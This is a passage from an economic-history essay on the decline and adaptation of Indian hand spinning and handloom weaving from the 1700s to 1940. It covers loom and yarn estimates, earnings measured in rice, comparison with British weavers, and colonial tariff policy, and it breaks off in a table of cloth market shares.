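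The finest muslins outlasted the export trade because they had never been part of it; rich Indians ordered them specially. Weavers made some for the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, and the British official James Taylor judged them "fully equal" to those of the Mughal court. By 1898 buyers found the best muslins very hard to get, but some families still specialised in muslin and jamdani between the world wars.

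Nagar attributes this late decline to changing Indian taste, since no machine made similar cloth and plenty of Indian princes, landlords and merchants could still afford it. Benares, a silk-weaving centre that copied jamdani designs from Bengal, did well in the same period. The writer Nirad Chaudhuri, who grew up near Dacca, remembered women wearing their best Benares silk saris for a festival and did not mention Dacca cloth. Taste is a plausible explanation, but one man's memories are weak evidence for it.

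Dacca's export trade was a small part of Bengal's cotton industry, but its fame has made its losses seem typical of Bengal. In 1776 the trade used about 660,000 pounds of cotton, equal to about 2 per cent of the weight of yarn used by Bengal's handlooms, which was then just under 30 million pounds a year. Its share of employment was larger, because fine yarn takes longer to spin. If ordinary spinners made 37 pounds a year, as Nagar assumes, Dacca's export trade employed perhaps a tenth of Bengal's spinners.

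### Bengal and the cotton shock of the 1860s

Nagar estimates that yarn use in Bengal rose from 23–25 million pounds a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to nearly 30 million in the decades after 1757, when the East India Company won the battle of Plassey and gained control of the province. These estimates do not support the view of some historians that Bengal's weavers were ruined in the years after the battle. Yarn use later fell to about 25 million pounds, a drop equivalent to the work of some 62,500 weavers and 100,000 spinners, which is Nagar's upper limit for the loss in normal years before the 1830s. It grew again from the early 1820s, and machine-made yarn supplied much of the increase.

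Indrajit Ray, another historian of Bengal's industries, puts the loss at about half a million jobs between the eighteenth century and the late 1840s, for a larger area that includes Bihar. But Ray assumes that each additional yard of imported cloth replaced a yard woven in Bengal. As Nagar points out, this measures how many more people would have been weaving if exports had continued and Bengal had made all its own cloth, rather than how far the number of weavers actually fell.

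The large fall came after 1861, and Nagar thinks high cotton prices were the main cause. Until then, most foreign mills had not bought north Indian cotton because its fibres were too short. Traders called this cotton "Bengal", although little of it grew there. Merchants shipped large amounts to Britain between 1816 and 1819 and found that the machinery could not handle it. From 1795 to 1859, almost three-quarters of the cotton exported from Bengal went to China, which had no spinning mills, and less than a fifth went to Britain. Bengal's hand spinners were therefore competing for cotton mainly with other hand spinners.

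That ended when the American Civil War brought foreign mills into the market permanently. Cotton prices rose and did not return to their old level, so weavers who still used hand-spun yarn suffered along with the spinners. Bengal's handlooms used much less yarn in the following decades, and the decline was largely over by 1890. Several spinning mills opened in Calcutta around 1880. They ended hand spinning but also sold yarn to a handloom trade that was beginning to recover.

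Nagar's figures for the years just before the war exaggerate the drop, because the Indian rebellion of 1857 and a war in China had reduced cotton exports and left unusually large amounts in Bengal. With normal exports, the province would have used about 30 million pounds of yarn. The effects of expensive cotton and cheap cloth are also hard to separate. British cloth had been arriving in large quantities for two decades without causing a comparable fall, which supports Nagar's explanation, but railways were carrying that cloth further inland in the same years that cotton became expensive.

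### Madras, the Punjab and the Central Provinces

Handlooms in Madras, the British province that covered most of south India, survived the cotton shock much better. Nagar finds no fall in their number during the nineteenth century, though the population grew faster. Their number grew in the twentieth century, and by 1942 Madras had about 329,000 handlooms, more than twice as many as Bengal, which had a larger population.

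Prasannan Parthasarathi argues instead for a major decline in the south between 1790 and 1820 and another in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. He also objects to relying on loom counts, and the objection is fair. A weaver short of orders might keep a loom but use it for only part of the year, and a count would miss that loss.

Nagar replies that the case for the earlier decline depends on two local reports. One records a loss of 3,000 looms in Rajahmundry, an export centre, when the province had at least 200,000, according to Konrad Specker's study of the Madras handlooms. The other compares 10,710 looms in one part of the Vizagapatam district before 1800 with 11,000 in the whole district in 1819. But officials in Vizagapatam plainly missed many looms, since they reported 7,287 in 1860 and 34,004 in 1870, and nobody thinks the trade grew nearly fivefold in ten years.

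Looms were probably undercounted because weavers hid them to avoid a tax that Madras levied until 1862. Wielenga (2016), in *Repertoires of Resistance*, describes weavers moving to neighbouring districts when the tax was due, or pretending to work for the East India Company, whose employees were exempt. In Kanchipuram they resisted more openly. When an official seized some weavers' property in 1843, about 2,000 people came and took it back. By the time he returned with a hundred armed men, the crowd had grown to 6,000.

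Nagar allows for hidden looms by multiplying the counts before 1870 by 1.44. This is reasonable as an average, but in Vizagapatam the count rose by a factor of 4.7, so a single multiplier could be badly wrong for any one place. The south's early loom counts are too poor to prove or rule out the decline Parthasarathi describes between 1790 and 1820. Nagar has a better argument against the second decline, between 1850 and 1880. If weaving had shrunk then, it would have had to grow extraordinarily fast afterwards to reach the twentieth-century estimates, which mostly come from sales of mill yarn instead of loom counts.

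Wielenga also found a first-hand report of hardship. In 1845 the official in charge of the Kurnool district wrote that the loom tax had become a real burden since English imports had caused a general decline in weaving. He was writing about the tax, and he gave his opinion of one district rather than a count. Still, a weaver who kept his loom could well have been selling less cloth or getting a lower price for it.

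Handloom weaving grew in the Punjab, in the north-west. Nagar estimates that handlooms there used 31 million pounds of yarn in 1861, about 50 million in the early 1880s and 65 million in 1940. The early figures come from the cotton supply and the later ones from loom counts, so they are not strictly comparable, but a doubling is too large to dismiss. Punjabi cloth was much coarser than that of Bengal or Madras, and hand spinning lasted longer in the Punjab than anywhere else. According to one of the 1942 committee's tables, 35 million of the 49 million pounds of yarn that the Punjab's handlooms used was hand-spun. The national series allows only 30 million pounds of hand-spun yarn for all of India in 1940, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. In the Central Provinces, by contrast, the provincial government reported that over 99 per cent of the yarn was machine-spun.

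The number of looms in south Bihar fell by about half, from the 42,888 that Francis Buchanan Hamilton counted in about 1810 to about 21,600 in the committee's figures for the same districts. Bihar, the subject of Bagchi's comparison, may have been one of the worst-affected regions.

Two detailed studies cover the Central Provinces. According to Nagar's summary of the first, by Sumit Guha, hand spinning shrank after 1860 while the number of weavers held up until the twentieth century. The second, *'Deindustrialization' Revisited*, gives reasons to be careful with such numbers. The 1881 census counted 129,559 Koshtis, the caste that wove high-quality silk goods, up from 102,735 in 1872, and the census commissioner concluded that weavers were holding their own. J. B. Fuller, an official in the same province, saw that the census takers had mistakenly treated caste as occupation, so a Koshti who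 had given up the loom could still appear as a weaver. People also reported their caste as their occupation themselves, especially if their new work had a lower status than weaving.

Famine hurt some weaving castes much more than others. The 1901 census, taken after the famines of the 1890s, recorded 3.7 per cent fewer Koshtis and 20 per cent fewer Koris, who wove coarse cloth. The population as a whole had fallen by 8.3 per cent. Coarse cloth may have been safe from the power loom, but its weavers and their customers were poor. Skilled weavers were also vulnerable. In the famine of 1907–08, about half of the province's relief spending went to weavers, mostly in Nagpur and Burhanpur, where much of the finer work was done by hand.

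### How weavers adapted

Most weavers had switched to mill yarn by 1900, which was the first and easiest change. Changing the loom took longer. The 1942 committee found flying shuttles on 81 per cent of looms in Madras and 67 per cent in Bengal, but only 5 per cent in the Punjab. The Punjab's figure was probably low partly because hand-spun yarn often broke under the strain of the faster shuttle, so a weaver there who wanted to work faster would first have had to stop buying from local spinners.

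Roy (2021), in *Useful & Reliable*, gives other reasons why the flying shuttle spread so slowly even though it was cheap. Village markets were small and depended on the harvest, so a weaver who made more cloth could not count on selling it. Many households also wove on looms set in a pit in the floor, which kept the yarn moist but left little room for attachments such as the jacquard, a mechanism that lifts the warp threads to make complex patterns. Roy says the flying shuttle remained rare in rural weaving, which fits the Punjab but can hardly have been true of Madras by 1942, when four looms in five had one.

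Officials promoted new equipment with mixed results. At Salem, in Madras, Alfred Chatterton tested two improved looms and found that the weavers were not strong enough to drive them. The Central Provinces' industries department sold an average of 1,219 flying-shuttle attachments a year in the 1920s, but only 534 a year in the 1930s. Around 1930 some of Nagpur's Koshtis burned theirs because they could not sell the extra cloth. Caste leaders strongly influenced such decisions. P. Theagaraya Chetty, a politician and weaving entrepreneur, helped spread the flying shuttle in Madras, but in one central Indian town the weavers' caste passed a resolution to go back to the old shuttle.

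Other weaving families moved from north India and the princely state of Hyderabad to towns such as Sholapur, which were within reach of Bombay's yarn and markets but had much lower wages than Bombay. At home, the whole household had prepared the yarn and woven it. In the new towns, men worked for wages in weaving workshops, while women and older relatives prepared the warps elsewhere, usually for a different owner. The workshops had room for dozens of frame looms, which could take attachments that pit looms could not. In Madura, a temple town in the south, weavers switched to synthetic dyes while keeping the look their cloth was known for. The town's thousands of pilgrims gave them a large and varied market in which to try out new goods.

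Western India had most of the country's cotton mills, yet handwork still employed more people there than the mills did. Haynes's *Small Town Capitalism in Western India* cites 1911 census figures showing 290,000 people making cotton or silk textiles at home in the Bombay Presidency, the main British province in the west, and 195,000 working in textile mills. Better-off weavers hired others to work in their workshops, a system Haynes calls "weaver capitalism". By the 1990s, after the switch to electric power looms, the old handloom towns of Surat and Bhiwandi officially had about 250,000 looms each. Most were in workshops with fewer than thirty workers, and descendants of the original weaving entrepreneurs often ran the firms.

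These towns and their family businesses survived, but often without the handloom. Haynes also gives more attention than Roy to the successful owners' workers, who were severely poor and depended heavily on their employers. According to a review of the book on H-Soz-Kult, an online forum for historians, many weaving families stayed poor in exchange for keeping some control over their own work, which they did by finding niche products and resisting merchants and workshop owners.

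Weavers in the south were losing their independence. In the early nineteenth century most owned a loom, and many bought their own yarn or wove yarn that a customer brought them. Master weavers, who supplied yarn to other weavers and sold the finished cloth, came to dominate the trade. A 1939 survey of Madras, which Wielenga cites, found that 30.5 per cent of weavers were hired workers and another 46.5 per cent wove under contract. The contract weavers usually worked at home on their own looms but depended on someone else for yarn, and a master weaver could stop supplying it when cloth was not selling. A count of looms would not show an independent weaver becoming a contract weaver.

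### Towns that left few records

Historians know most about the places that someone had a reason to document. The East India Company bought cloth at Dacca, and Taylor described the trade there in detail. Madras taxed looms and so had to count them. Few people kept records of village spinners, or of weavers who sold coarse cloth to their neighbours.

Migration makes this bias worse. Weavers who left a poor district for Sholapur appear in the history of Sholapur as evidence of growth. The village they left had fewer looms, but probably nobody wrote a study of it. Haynes's examples include Surat, Sholapur and Bhiwandi, all places where an industry did develop, as you would expect in a book about how small-town industry developed. Haynes accepts that hand production declined considerably in other regions and periods. A collection of such studies can show how some weavers kept going, but not what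 proportion did, because the towns are not a random sample.

The data have large gaps even for whole provinces. Nagar could not find or construct a long-run series on handloom activity for the Bombay Presidency, or for most of India outside Bengal, Madras and the Punjab.

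## Wage and price records: what happened to incomes and how long recovery took

To learn how well the weavers lived, which loom counts and yards of cloth don't measure, Nagar collected records of weavers' and spinners' earnings and converted the money into the weight of rice it would buy. The results for weavers seem contradictory at first. The income from weaving plain cloth fell steeply after 1840, but the recorded earnings of actual weavers show no long-run fall between 1800 and 1940.

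### Turning money into rice

Prices rose a good deal over this period, so comparing weavers' incomes in rupees in 1810 and 1930 is of little use for judging how well they ate. Rice earnings, which are a year's income divided by the price of rice at the time, avoid this problem. A weaver who earned 25 rupees a year when a rupee bought 15 kilograms of rice had rice earnings of 375 kilograms. The measure is crude because it ignores rent and fuel, and because many people in western India ate more millet than rice.

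Clingingsmith and Williamson use a different measure, the "own-wage", which they trace back to 1765. It divides pay by the price of what the worker makes, so it measures how expensive labour was for a producer. If cloth prices fell faster than weavers' pay, the own-wage would rise even if weavers could afford less food.

Nagar's implied income series runs from 1843 to 1940. It follows an imaginary weaver near a port who keeps making the same plain cloth that British factories sent to India, and so has to match the import price. The weaver's yearly income is the import price of a square yard minus the cost of its yarn, multiplied by the number of square yards one weaver made in a year, and divided by the price of rice.

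An example with invented prices illustrates how cheaper cloth could reduce such a weaver's income. Suppose a square yard sold for 3 annas and contained 2 annas' worth of yarn. At 403 square yards a year, the weaver would earn 403 annas, or about 25 rupees. If the cloth then fell to 2.5 annas and the yarn to 1.8, the weaver would earn 0.7 annas a yard, or under 18 rupees a year. The weaver's income would have fallen by 30 per cent and the price of cloth by only 17 per cent, even though yarn was cheaper too.

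The same arithmetic magnifies errors in the prices of yarn and cloth, which are both approximate. The trade statistics gave the price of 40s yarn, which was finer than most Indian weavers used, so Nagar divided it by 1.5 to estimate the price of 20s. The import price of cloth needed a similar adjustment. With the invented prices above, a 10 per cent error in the price of cloth would change the estimate of the weaver's income by 30 per cent. The implied series is therefore more reliable for showing whether incomes rose or fell than for showing how much weavers earned.

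The other series is a decade-by-decade average of 593 reports of what weavers actually earned. The reports come from surveys, official district handbooks and government inquiries.

### Why one series fell and the other did not

Weavers' implied earnings fell considerably between 1840 and 1880 and began to rise again only after about 1920. Inland weavers felt the fall later, when the railways brought them cheap cloth. The rise after 1920 reflects the spread of the flying shuttle. Even then, Nagar thinks, only the very lowest-paid handloom weavers might have gained by making mill-type cloth.

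Some weavers of plain cloth gave up weaving. Others switched to kinds of cloth that power looms could not make cheaply, which many weavers had been making all along. Skilled weavers of these cloths earned well above a farm labourer's wage, and they kept that premium because machines did not compete with them.

Less skilled weavers moved between the loom and farm labour, so their earnings followed farm wages. Nagar finds that real farm wages were low and hardly changed, and these weavers' earnings stayed low too.

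The flying shuttle did not raise recorded earnings either, although output per weaver more than doubled between 1900 and 1940. Demand for handloom cloth was inelastic, so sales grew proportionally less than the price fell. Weavers made more cloth but got less for each yard, and their earnings measured in rice stayed roughly the same.

### The weavers missing from the average

The average covers only people who were still weaving when somebody recorded their earnings. Suppose a town has 100 weavers. Sixty make decorated saris and earn 400 kilograms of rice a year, and forty make plain dhotis and earn 300, so the average is 360. The price of dhotis falls, and the forty dhoti weavers leave for farm work that pays 220. The average for the town's remaining weavers is now 400 kilograms, 11 per cent above the old average, although nobody's pay has risen and the forty who left have lost more than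 a quarter of their income. The average for the original hundred has fallen to 328.

This survivor bias makes a flat average hard to interpret. If the worst-paid weavers left, the average should have risen, so a flat line could mean that those who stayed were earning somewhat less. When the trade grew again after 1880, low-paid newcomers could have pulled the average down. The reports don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether either of these happened.

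The reports are also very unevenly spread over time and place.

| Decade | Reports of weavers' earnings | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 10 | South India |
| 1810s | 46 | Bihar and Bengal |
| 1820s and 1830s | 0 | |
| 1840s | 1 | Dacca |
| 1850s | 2 | Dacca |
| 1860s | 0 | |
| 1870s | 10 | Western India |
| 1880s | 32 | Western India and the Punjab |
| 1890s | 14 | Bombay Presidency |
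| 1900s | 1 | A 1906 work on handloom weaving |
| 1910s | 0 | |
| 1920s | 124 | South India |
| 1930s | 214 | Hyderabad |
| 1940 | 139 | The 1942 government committee and a Bengal survey |

The only three reports from between 1820 and 1869 come from James Taylor's accounts of Dacca, and Nagar left the highest out of the average because it concerned an unusually fine cloth. So there is almost no evidence of what weavers actually earned in the decades when implied earnings collapsed. If their pay had halved in the 1850s and recovered by the 1870s, the average might not show it.

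The reports could not have shown a fall in weavers' earnings in Bihar in the middle of the century, because those from that period come from Dacca and then from western India. Some of the "observed" earnings are also partly calculated. For 16 of the 46 reports from the 1810s, Nagar worked out the weaver's income from a table of output and prices.

The evidence is better for comparing the two ends of the period, with 56 reports from before 1820 and 477 from 1920 onwards. These reports do not suggest that people still weaving in the 1930s were poorer than weavers had been under the East India Company. But in a separate chapter on South India around 1800, Nagar finds that labour earnings in several districts were already close to subsistence. Coarse-cloth weavers earning that little could hardly have kept weaving after a large pay cut, so the average may have stayed flat partly because anyone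 who fell much below it had to stop.

### What happened to those who left

The image of skilled weavers "thrown back on the soil", as Clingingsmith and Williamson put it, was a powerful metaphor for Indian nationalists. Most former weavers probably went into farming, since most of the work in India was there, but the evidence about them is indirect.

A weaver who could choose would leave once weaving paid less than field labour, so the farm wage limited how much income he could lose. A weaver of coarse village cloth who had never earned much more than a labourer may have lost little, but a full-time town weaver could lose a great deal, because his skill was worth nothing in a field. The limit held only if there was work to find. A former weaver who rented land might have to hand over about half the crop, as many tenants in Madras did.

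Farming offered little hope of catching up later, either. According to Nagar, productivity in Indian agriculture, which most people depended on, did not grow during this period. The wage evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because the farm-region wages after 1880 in the data for the thesis's economic model are an assumption. Nagar holds them constant in terms of millet because income per head was stagnant, and says that other data support this.

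The mills could employ only a small fraction of the people displaced. Hand spinning and handloom weaving together lost the equivalent of about 2.5 million full-time jobs between 1860 and 1880, and in 1880 Indian cotton mills employed about 44,000 people. Even if every mill worker had been a hand spinner or handloom weaver, the mills would have replaced less than 2 per cent of the lost jobs. They employed about half a million people by 1940, too late to help those who had lost work in the 1870s.

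Some weavers left their district and went on weaving elsewhere, which in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could even raise their incomes. Wielenga describes southern weavers dismantling their looms, moving outside the ruler's control and bargaining over the terms of their return. Rulers often had to cut taxes to get them back. The tactic later declined, perhaps partly because the East India Company controlled nearly all of the Madras Presidency by the 1800s, leaving fewer rival rulers to go to. Weavers who disappear from one district's records may therefore have been ruined, or may have moved and earned more elsewhere.

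Famine was the worst danger both for weavers who kept weaving and for those who left the trade. It reduced the amount of rice a weaver's earnings could buy in two ways. Food prices rose, so each rupee bought less, and families who were spending everything on food stopped buying cloth, so weavers earned fewer rupees. Former weavers who worked in the fields were no safer, because a failed harvest also took away farm work.

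Contemporaries recognised that weavers were at particular risk. The Economic Journal published *Notes on the Distress Amongst the Hand-Weavers in the Bombay Presidency*, about the famine of 1896–97, and relief organisers in Benares and other cities arranged weaving work for them. In the Central Provinces, the number of Koris fell by a fifth, but the census figures don't show how many died and how many moved away.

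The earnings average includes no reports from these years. Its 14 reports for the 1890s come from a study published in 1896, the year the famine began, and the next report is from 1906. A decade's average based on ordinary years can look stable even if weavers could not buy enough food in one year of the decade.

### Hand spinners

A spinner earned the difference between the price of yarn and the price of cotton. Mill yarn lowered the price she could charge, and after 1861 foreign demand for north Indian cotton raised her costs.

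Nagar calculates spinners' implied earnings in much the same way as weavers', using 37 pounds of yarn a year and taking off 15 per cent because hand-spun yarn was worth less than mill yarn. The observed figures come from six reports, one every twenty years from 1820 to 1920, each from a different survey. Nagar discarded another, from South India in 1800, because it showed a spinner of coarse yarn earning as much as the finest spinners in Bihar and was probably a mistake. Six reports are very few, but the implied and observed series follow much the same downward course, with the fall coming later in places that had poor transport. Spinners had almost no machine-resistant product to switch to, so the calculation assumes the same product that real spinners were selling.

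Spinners' pay probably fell before their numbers did. Nagar's economic model shows a large drop in spinners' earnings relative to other workers' between 1840 and 1860, when the estimated number of spinners was not falling. If that is right, many women went on spinning for less money, and the harm began earlier than counts of workers suggest.

Spinners had earned very little. Taylor estimated that a Dacca woman who spun the finest thread, some of the most skilled spinning in the world, made 16 rupees if she worked every day of the year, or about a penny a day. In a working year of 250 days she would have made about 10 rupees, and an ordinary spinner about 5. Nagar concludes that the collapse was not a major loss to Indian society as a whole.

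Losing the income from spinning could still hurt a poor family badly. On Buchanan Hamilton's figures for Bihar, spinning brought in 29 per cent of the money in a household with one afternoon spinner, one male day labourer and no other income. Nagar suggests that individual spinners had few other ways to earn, because they gave up only after the price had fallen a long way.

Many families did not allow women to work outside the home, which ruled out farm labour and factory work. Indian spinning mills, unlike those in most countries, hired mainly men anyway. Women in purdah (seclusion from men outside the family) could spin indoors and still sell the yarn. After rates fell, some women kept spinning because their families' customs left them no other way to earn. Nagar thinks the loss of this income probably also weakened women's bargaining power at home. That is plausible, but the wage records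 don't show how families divided their money.

### Britain's handloom weavers

Wage records are much fuller for Britain's handloom weavers than for India's, and the British weavers' pay moved very differently. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) bring these records together in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* as part of an argument about machinery and wages.

Cheap yarn made British weavers prosperous at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Almost all weaving was still done by hand, so the extra yarn increased demand for weavers. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Indian weavers may have had a smaller boom when mill yarn reached them in the 1820s, but Nagar's collection has no earnings reports from that decade or the next.

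Then British handloom weavers' pay collapsed. In the statistician George Wood's series, they earned 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 shillings and 3 pence in 1820 and 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings in both 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson, using the economic historian Robert Allen's price index, find that the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of their level in the best years, and then fell further.

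In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly pay would buy, a measure much like rice earnings. The average of the four weights fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers had petitioned for the inquiry and had reason to stress their poverty, but the independent wage series support their account. The weekly figures may understate the fall, since by the 1830s weavers reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

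The power loom can't have caused the early fall in weavers' pay, because in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, argues that low pay delayed the power loom, because manufacturers had so little to save by buying one. Overcrowding is a more likely cause. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. The number of power looms then grew from about 14,000 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833, which removed any chance that pay would recover.

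Allen (2018) estimates that the power loom displaced a quarter of a million British cotton handloom weavers. Nagar guesses that at least 150,000 wool and linen weavers should be added to that figure.

Many English handloom weavers held on for years at starvation wages. Some hated the idea of factory discipline, but there were also few other jobs nearby. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in the whole country in 1820. Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* estimates that handloom weavers made up about 40 per cent of the population of east Lancashire in the mid-1820s. Hunger drove them to an uprising there in April 1826.

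New jobs in the same industry did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that the power loom created many jobs in the worsted trade around Bradford, but employers gave them to women and girls, and the male weavers lost their work entirely. In India, most of those who lost spinning work were women, while the mills hired mostly men.

Real wages in Britain as a whole took decades to improve. Most of the series compared by Acemoglu and Johnson show little or no rise before the late 1820s, though wages adjusted with Gregory Clark's price index turn up in the 1810s. Economic historians broadly agree that real wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s, but cotton factory workers saw little improvement until about 1850. For a weaver who was doing well in 1800, even the steady rise of the 1830s was more than thirty years away, longer than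 many people's working lives.

British workers were eventually able to move into other work. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a commissioner who investigated the weavers and wanted to help the weaver "transfer his labour to other channels of industry". By the 1840s such work existed. The share of people working in agriculture was falling, railways had been expanding since the 1830s, and heavy industry followed. Not all of this work paid well at first. Northumberland coal miners earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800. In India, weavers who left the loom mostly joined a farm workforce whose output per person was not growing, and the mills were far too small to change that.

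### How long recovery took

The number of handloom weavers in India fell to a low around 1880 and had recovered by about 1900, when those still weaving earned about as much as weavers had a century earlier. But implied earnings from weaving plain cloth of the kind mills made started falling in the 1840s and did not begin to recover until the 1920s. Hand spinning never recovered, nor did handloom weaving in Britain.

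The records don't show how long displaced households took to recover. That would require the incomes of the same families before and after they lost their work, which neither the Indian reports nor the British wage series contain. The British series also average the wages of whoever was in the trade at the time. The trade's recovery is a poor guide to that of the households, because a man who gave up his loom at thirty in 1870 was sixty by 1900, and the weavers of that year may have included neither him nor his sons. We also don't know how many of the women who stopped spinning ever replaced the income.

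The next generation's prospects depended on wages across the whole economy. A Lancashire weaver's child who started work around 1840 entered an economy where real wages were rising, but a child of Indian weavers who had turned to farm labour in the 1870s did not. According to Nagar, Indian living standards were no higher in 1980 than in 1800, so a family that fell from skilled weaving to field labour could not count on general growth to make up the loss. Some children must have returned to the loom, acquired land or found mill work, but wage and price records cannot show how many.

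## Laws, tariffs and ownership records: who captured the gains

Machines made yarn and plain cloth far cheaper, but wage records suggest that hand spinners and weavers of plain cloth got little of the benefit. Laws, tariffs and ownership records help show who gained. Nationalists charged that Britain wrote the rules to benefit its own manufacturers, and on the whole it did, as British officials sometimes admitted. But Indian mill owners and handloom weavers also competed with each other, so a tax that hurt one group could help the other.

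### British law and Indian exports

Parliament passed the first of two Calico Acts in 1700. According to its title, the act was meant to employ the poor by encouraging English manufactures. From September 1701 it banned the import of most cotton textiles into England, and a second act in 1721 restricted the sale of most cotton cloth. As Clingingsmith and Williamson point out, Parliament protected textile makers at home but left the Atlantic trade open to competition. Indian textiles fell from over 20 per cent of English trade with southern Europe in the 1720s to about 6 per cent by the 1780s.

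Much of what foreign buyers paid never reached India. Nagar cites Michael Twomey's finding that between 1797 and 1806 Indian cloth sold in Britain for almost double its invoice price in India. The difference covered freight, customs duties and the profits of the East India Company, which had a monopoly on importing the cloth.

Exports were a small share of India's cloth output, however. Roy estimates the share at only 1 or 2 per cent in 1795. Twomey gives a higher figure for the late-eighteenth-century peak, 50 million square yards, but that is still under 5 per cent of what Indian looms made in 1820. Measuring in yards understates the work involved, because export cloth tended to be finer than average. The export trade was also concentrated in a few places, such as Dacca.

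### The East India Company in Bengal and Madras

After 1757 the Company governed Bengal as well as buying its cloth. It paid weavers in advance, and its agents could now use government power to enforce the bargain. Nationalist writers accused these agents of terrorising weavers. The estimates of Bengal's yarn use show that weavers kept working, but they can't show whether the accusation is true, because a weaver who had to sell too cheaply would have used as much yarn as one who got a fair price.

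The Company also began buying cloth for export with Bengal's own tax revenue, so the loss fell on Bengal's taxpayers. It spent £8,394,000 this way between 1762 and 1771, according to an estimate by Rama Dev Roy that Gadre cites. Weavers still received money for their work, and Nagar thinks this spending makes it unlikely that the Company ruined them.

The Madras loom tax was a small flat sum per loom, so it took a larger share of income from a weaver who was short of orders. It did not affect Indian mill owners, because nobody had built a cotton factory in Madras before the tax ended in 1862. It also did not apply to looms in Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, whose cloth competed for the same customers.

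### India's tariff and Lancashire's objections

According to *A History of Indian Taxation*, India's tariff in the early years of British rule favoured British industry at the expense of Indian manufactures. Free trade came later, and the book argues that Britain imposed it for purposes other than India's.

British manufacturers watched the Indian tariff closely. In 1875 T. C. Hope introduced a tariff bill in the Council of the Governor General of India, the colonial legislature. Customs officers were charging duty on official valuations set in 1871, which were now too high because prices had fallen. The Manchester Chamber of Commerce complained that the outdated valuations added nearly one per cent to the rate of duty on cotton goods. Between 1878 and 1882 the government abolished its import duties in stages, until it taxed almost no imports except salt and liquor.

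India brought the duties back because the rupee was falling and its budget was in deficit. In March 1894 it put a duty of 5 per cent on most imports, but the government in London would not allow one on cotton. Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, shows that in the same month an MP asked the Secretary of State for India, Henry Fowler, whether he would accept a cotton duty if India also taxed its own mills. Fowler replied that an excise, a tax on goods made inside the country, would remove "a serious objection".

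In December India taxed imported cotton yarn and cloth at 5 per cent and put a matching excise on the finer yarn its own mills made. James Westland, the member of the Governor General's Council in charge of finance, said it would not be honest to pretend that the government had proposed the excise "on its own merits" (Council of the Governor General of India, *Abstract of the Proceedings*, 17 December). London had required it, on the instructions of the House of Commons, so that the import duty would not protect Indian industry.

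London also decided which yarn to tax. The Indian government wanted to tax only yarn finer than 24 count, because just 2 in every 1,000 pounds of imported yarn were 24 count or coarser. Fowler insisted on a limit of 20, and Hansard records him confirming it in February 1895. A member of the Council of the Governor General of India later said that the evidence for 24 had satisfied many of his colleagues.

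Lancashire manufacturers still thought the arrangement unfair, because importers paid duty on the full value of their cloth, while Indian mills paid only on the yarn in theirs. In the Hansard debate *Import Duties on Indian Cotton*, one speaker also claimed that the exemption for coarse yarn practically gave Indian mills a monopoly.

The grievance was real but small. Westland compared ordinary grey shirting from Manchester, taxed on a value of about 8 annas a pound, with similar cloth from an Indian mill, taxed only on its yarn, worth about 6 annas. At 5 per cent, the duty was 0.4 annas on the Manchester cloth and 0.3 on the Indian. The difference was a little over one per cent of the price, and Indian mill owners said that duties on their stores cancelled some or all of this advantage.

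The government gave way on both points. On 23 January 1896, Westland told the Council of the Governor General of India that Manchester had exaggerated its case and that Lancashire could hardly ever sell coarse cloth in India at a competitive price (*Abstract of the Proceedings*). He still proposed ending the exemption for coarse goods. The new law taxed all cloth from Indian mills at 3.5 per cent, the same rate as imported cloth, and left yarn untaxed.

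This remained the best-known nationalist grievance about cotton for decades. India had nearly free trade until the 1920s, when it began to protect its mills with substantial tariffs. Those tariffs were already high by the time British cloth received a preferential rate.

### What the tariffs did for weavers and for mill owners

The 1896 law favoured handloom weavers in two ways. It abolished the duties on yarn, which cut the handloom trade's costs because, according to Westland, practically all the yarn affected went to handloom weavers. The government also judged it neither practicable nor wise to tax village weaving directly, so handmade cloth was untaxed while its machine-made competitors were taxed at 3.5 per cent.

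The invented prices used earlier show roughly the most this could have been worth to a weaver of coarse cloth. If cloth sells for 3 annas a yard and contains 2 annas' worth of yarn, the weaver keeps 1 anna. If the mills add the whole excise to their price, the weaver can charge 3.1 annas and keep 1.1, about 10 per cent more. Weavers who competed with finer imported cloth also had cheaper yarn now, but they gained less because the duty on that cloth had fallen from 5 per cent.

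The relief on yarn was modest per weaver. The government expected to give up about 2 million rupees a year in yarn duties. Divided among the 2.84 million handloom weavers that Nagar estimates for 1900, that comes to about 11 annas each, or two or three days of a man's wages. Weavers who worked under contract did not buy their own yarn, so the saving went first to the master weavers who bought it.

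Mill owners had more reason to object, but the excise affected them unequally. Of the 94 mills in Bombay, 46 only spun yarn, and the new law freed them from the excise altogether. Cloth for export was also exempt. Mills that wove for Indian customers paid more. Westland expected the excise to raise at most 12 lakh rupees, up from 6 or 7, whereas the Bombay mill owners estimated 18. According to Hansard, Westland later accepted their figure for the purposes of the debate. He also thought the mills would pass the tax on to their customers, which would have made coarse cloth more expensive for the poor.

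Other parts of the tariff helped the mills. The 1894 law let machinery in free of duty because the government did not want to tax capital used in productive industry. In 1896 the government also promised to exempt sizing and china clay, which mills used in weaving. It was willing to tax Indian factories to satisfy Lancashire but did not try to stop anyone from building them.

The later protective tariffs kept out foreign cloth, but handloom weavers still had to compete with mills in Bombay and Ahmedabad, which the tariffs also protected. Duties on fine yarn also threatened to raise costs for weavers who depended on it. Handloom output grew under protection, but the number of weavers kept falling.

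### Who sold India's cloth

Nagar estimates how the money that Indians spent on cotton cloth was divided among the three kinds of producer:

| Year | Handlooms (% of value) | Indian mills (% of value) | Imports (% of value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 97.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 1840 | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 1860 | 56.2 | 0 | 43.8 |
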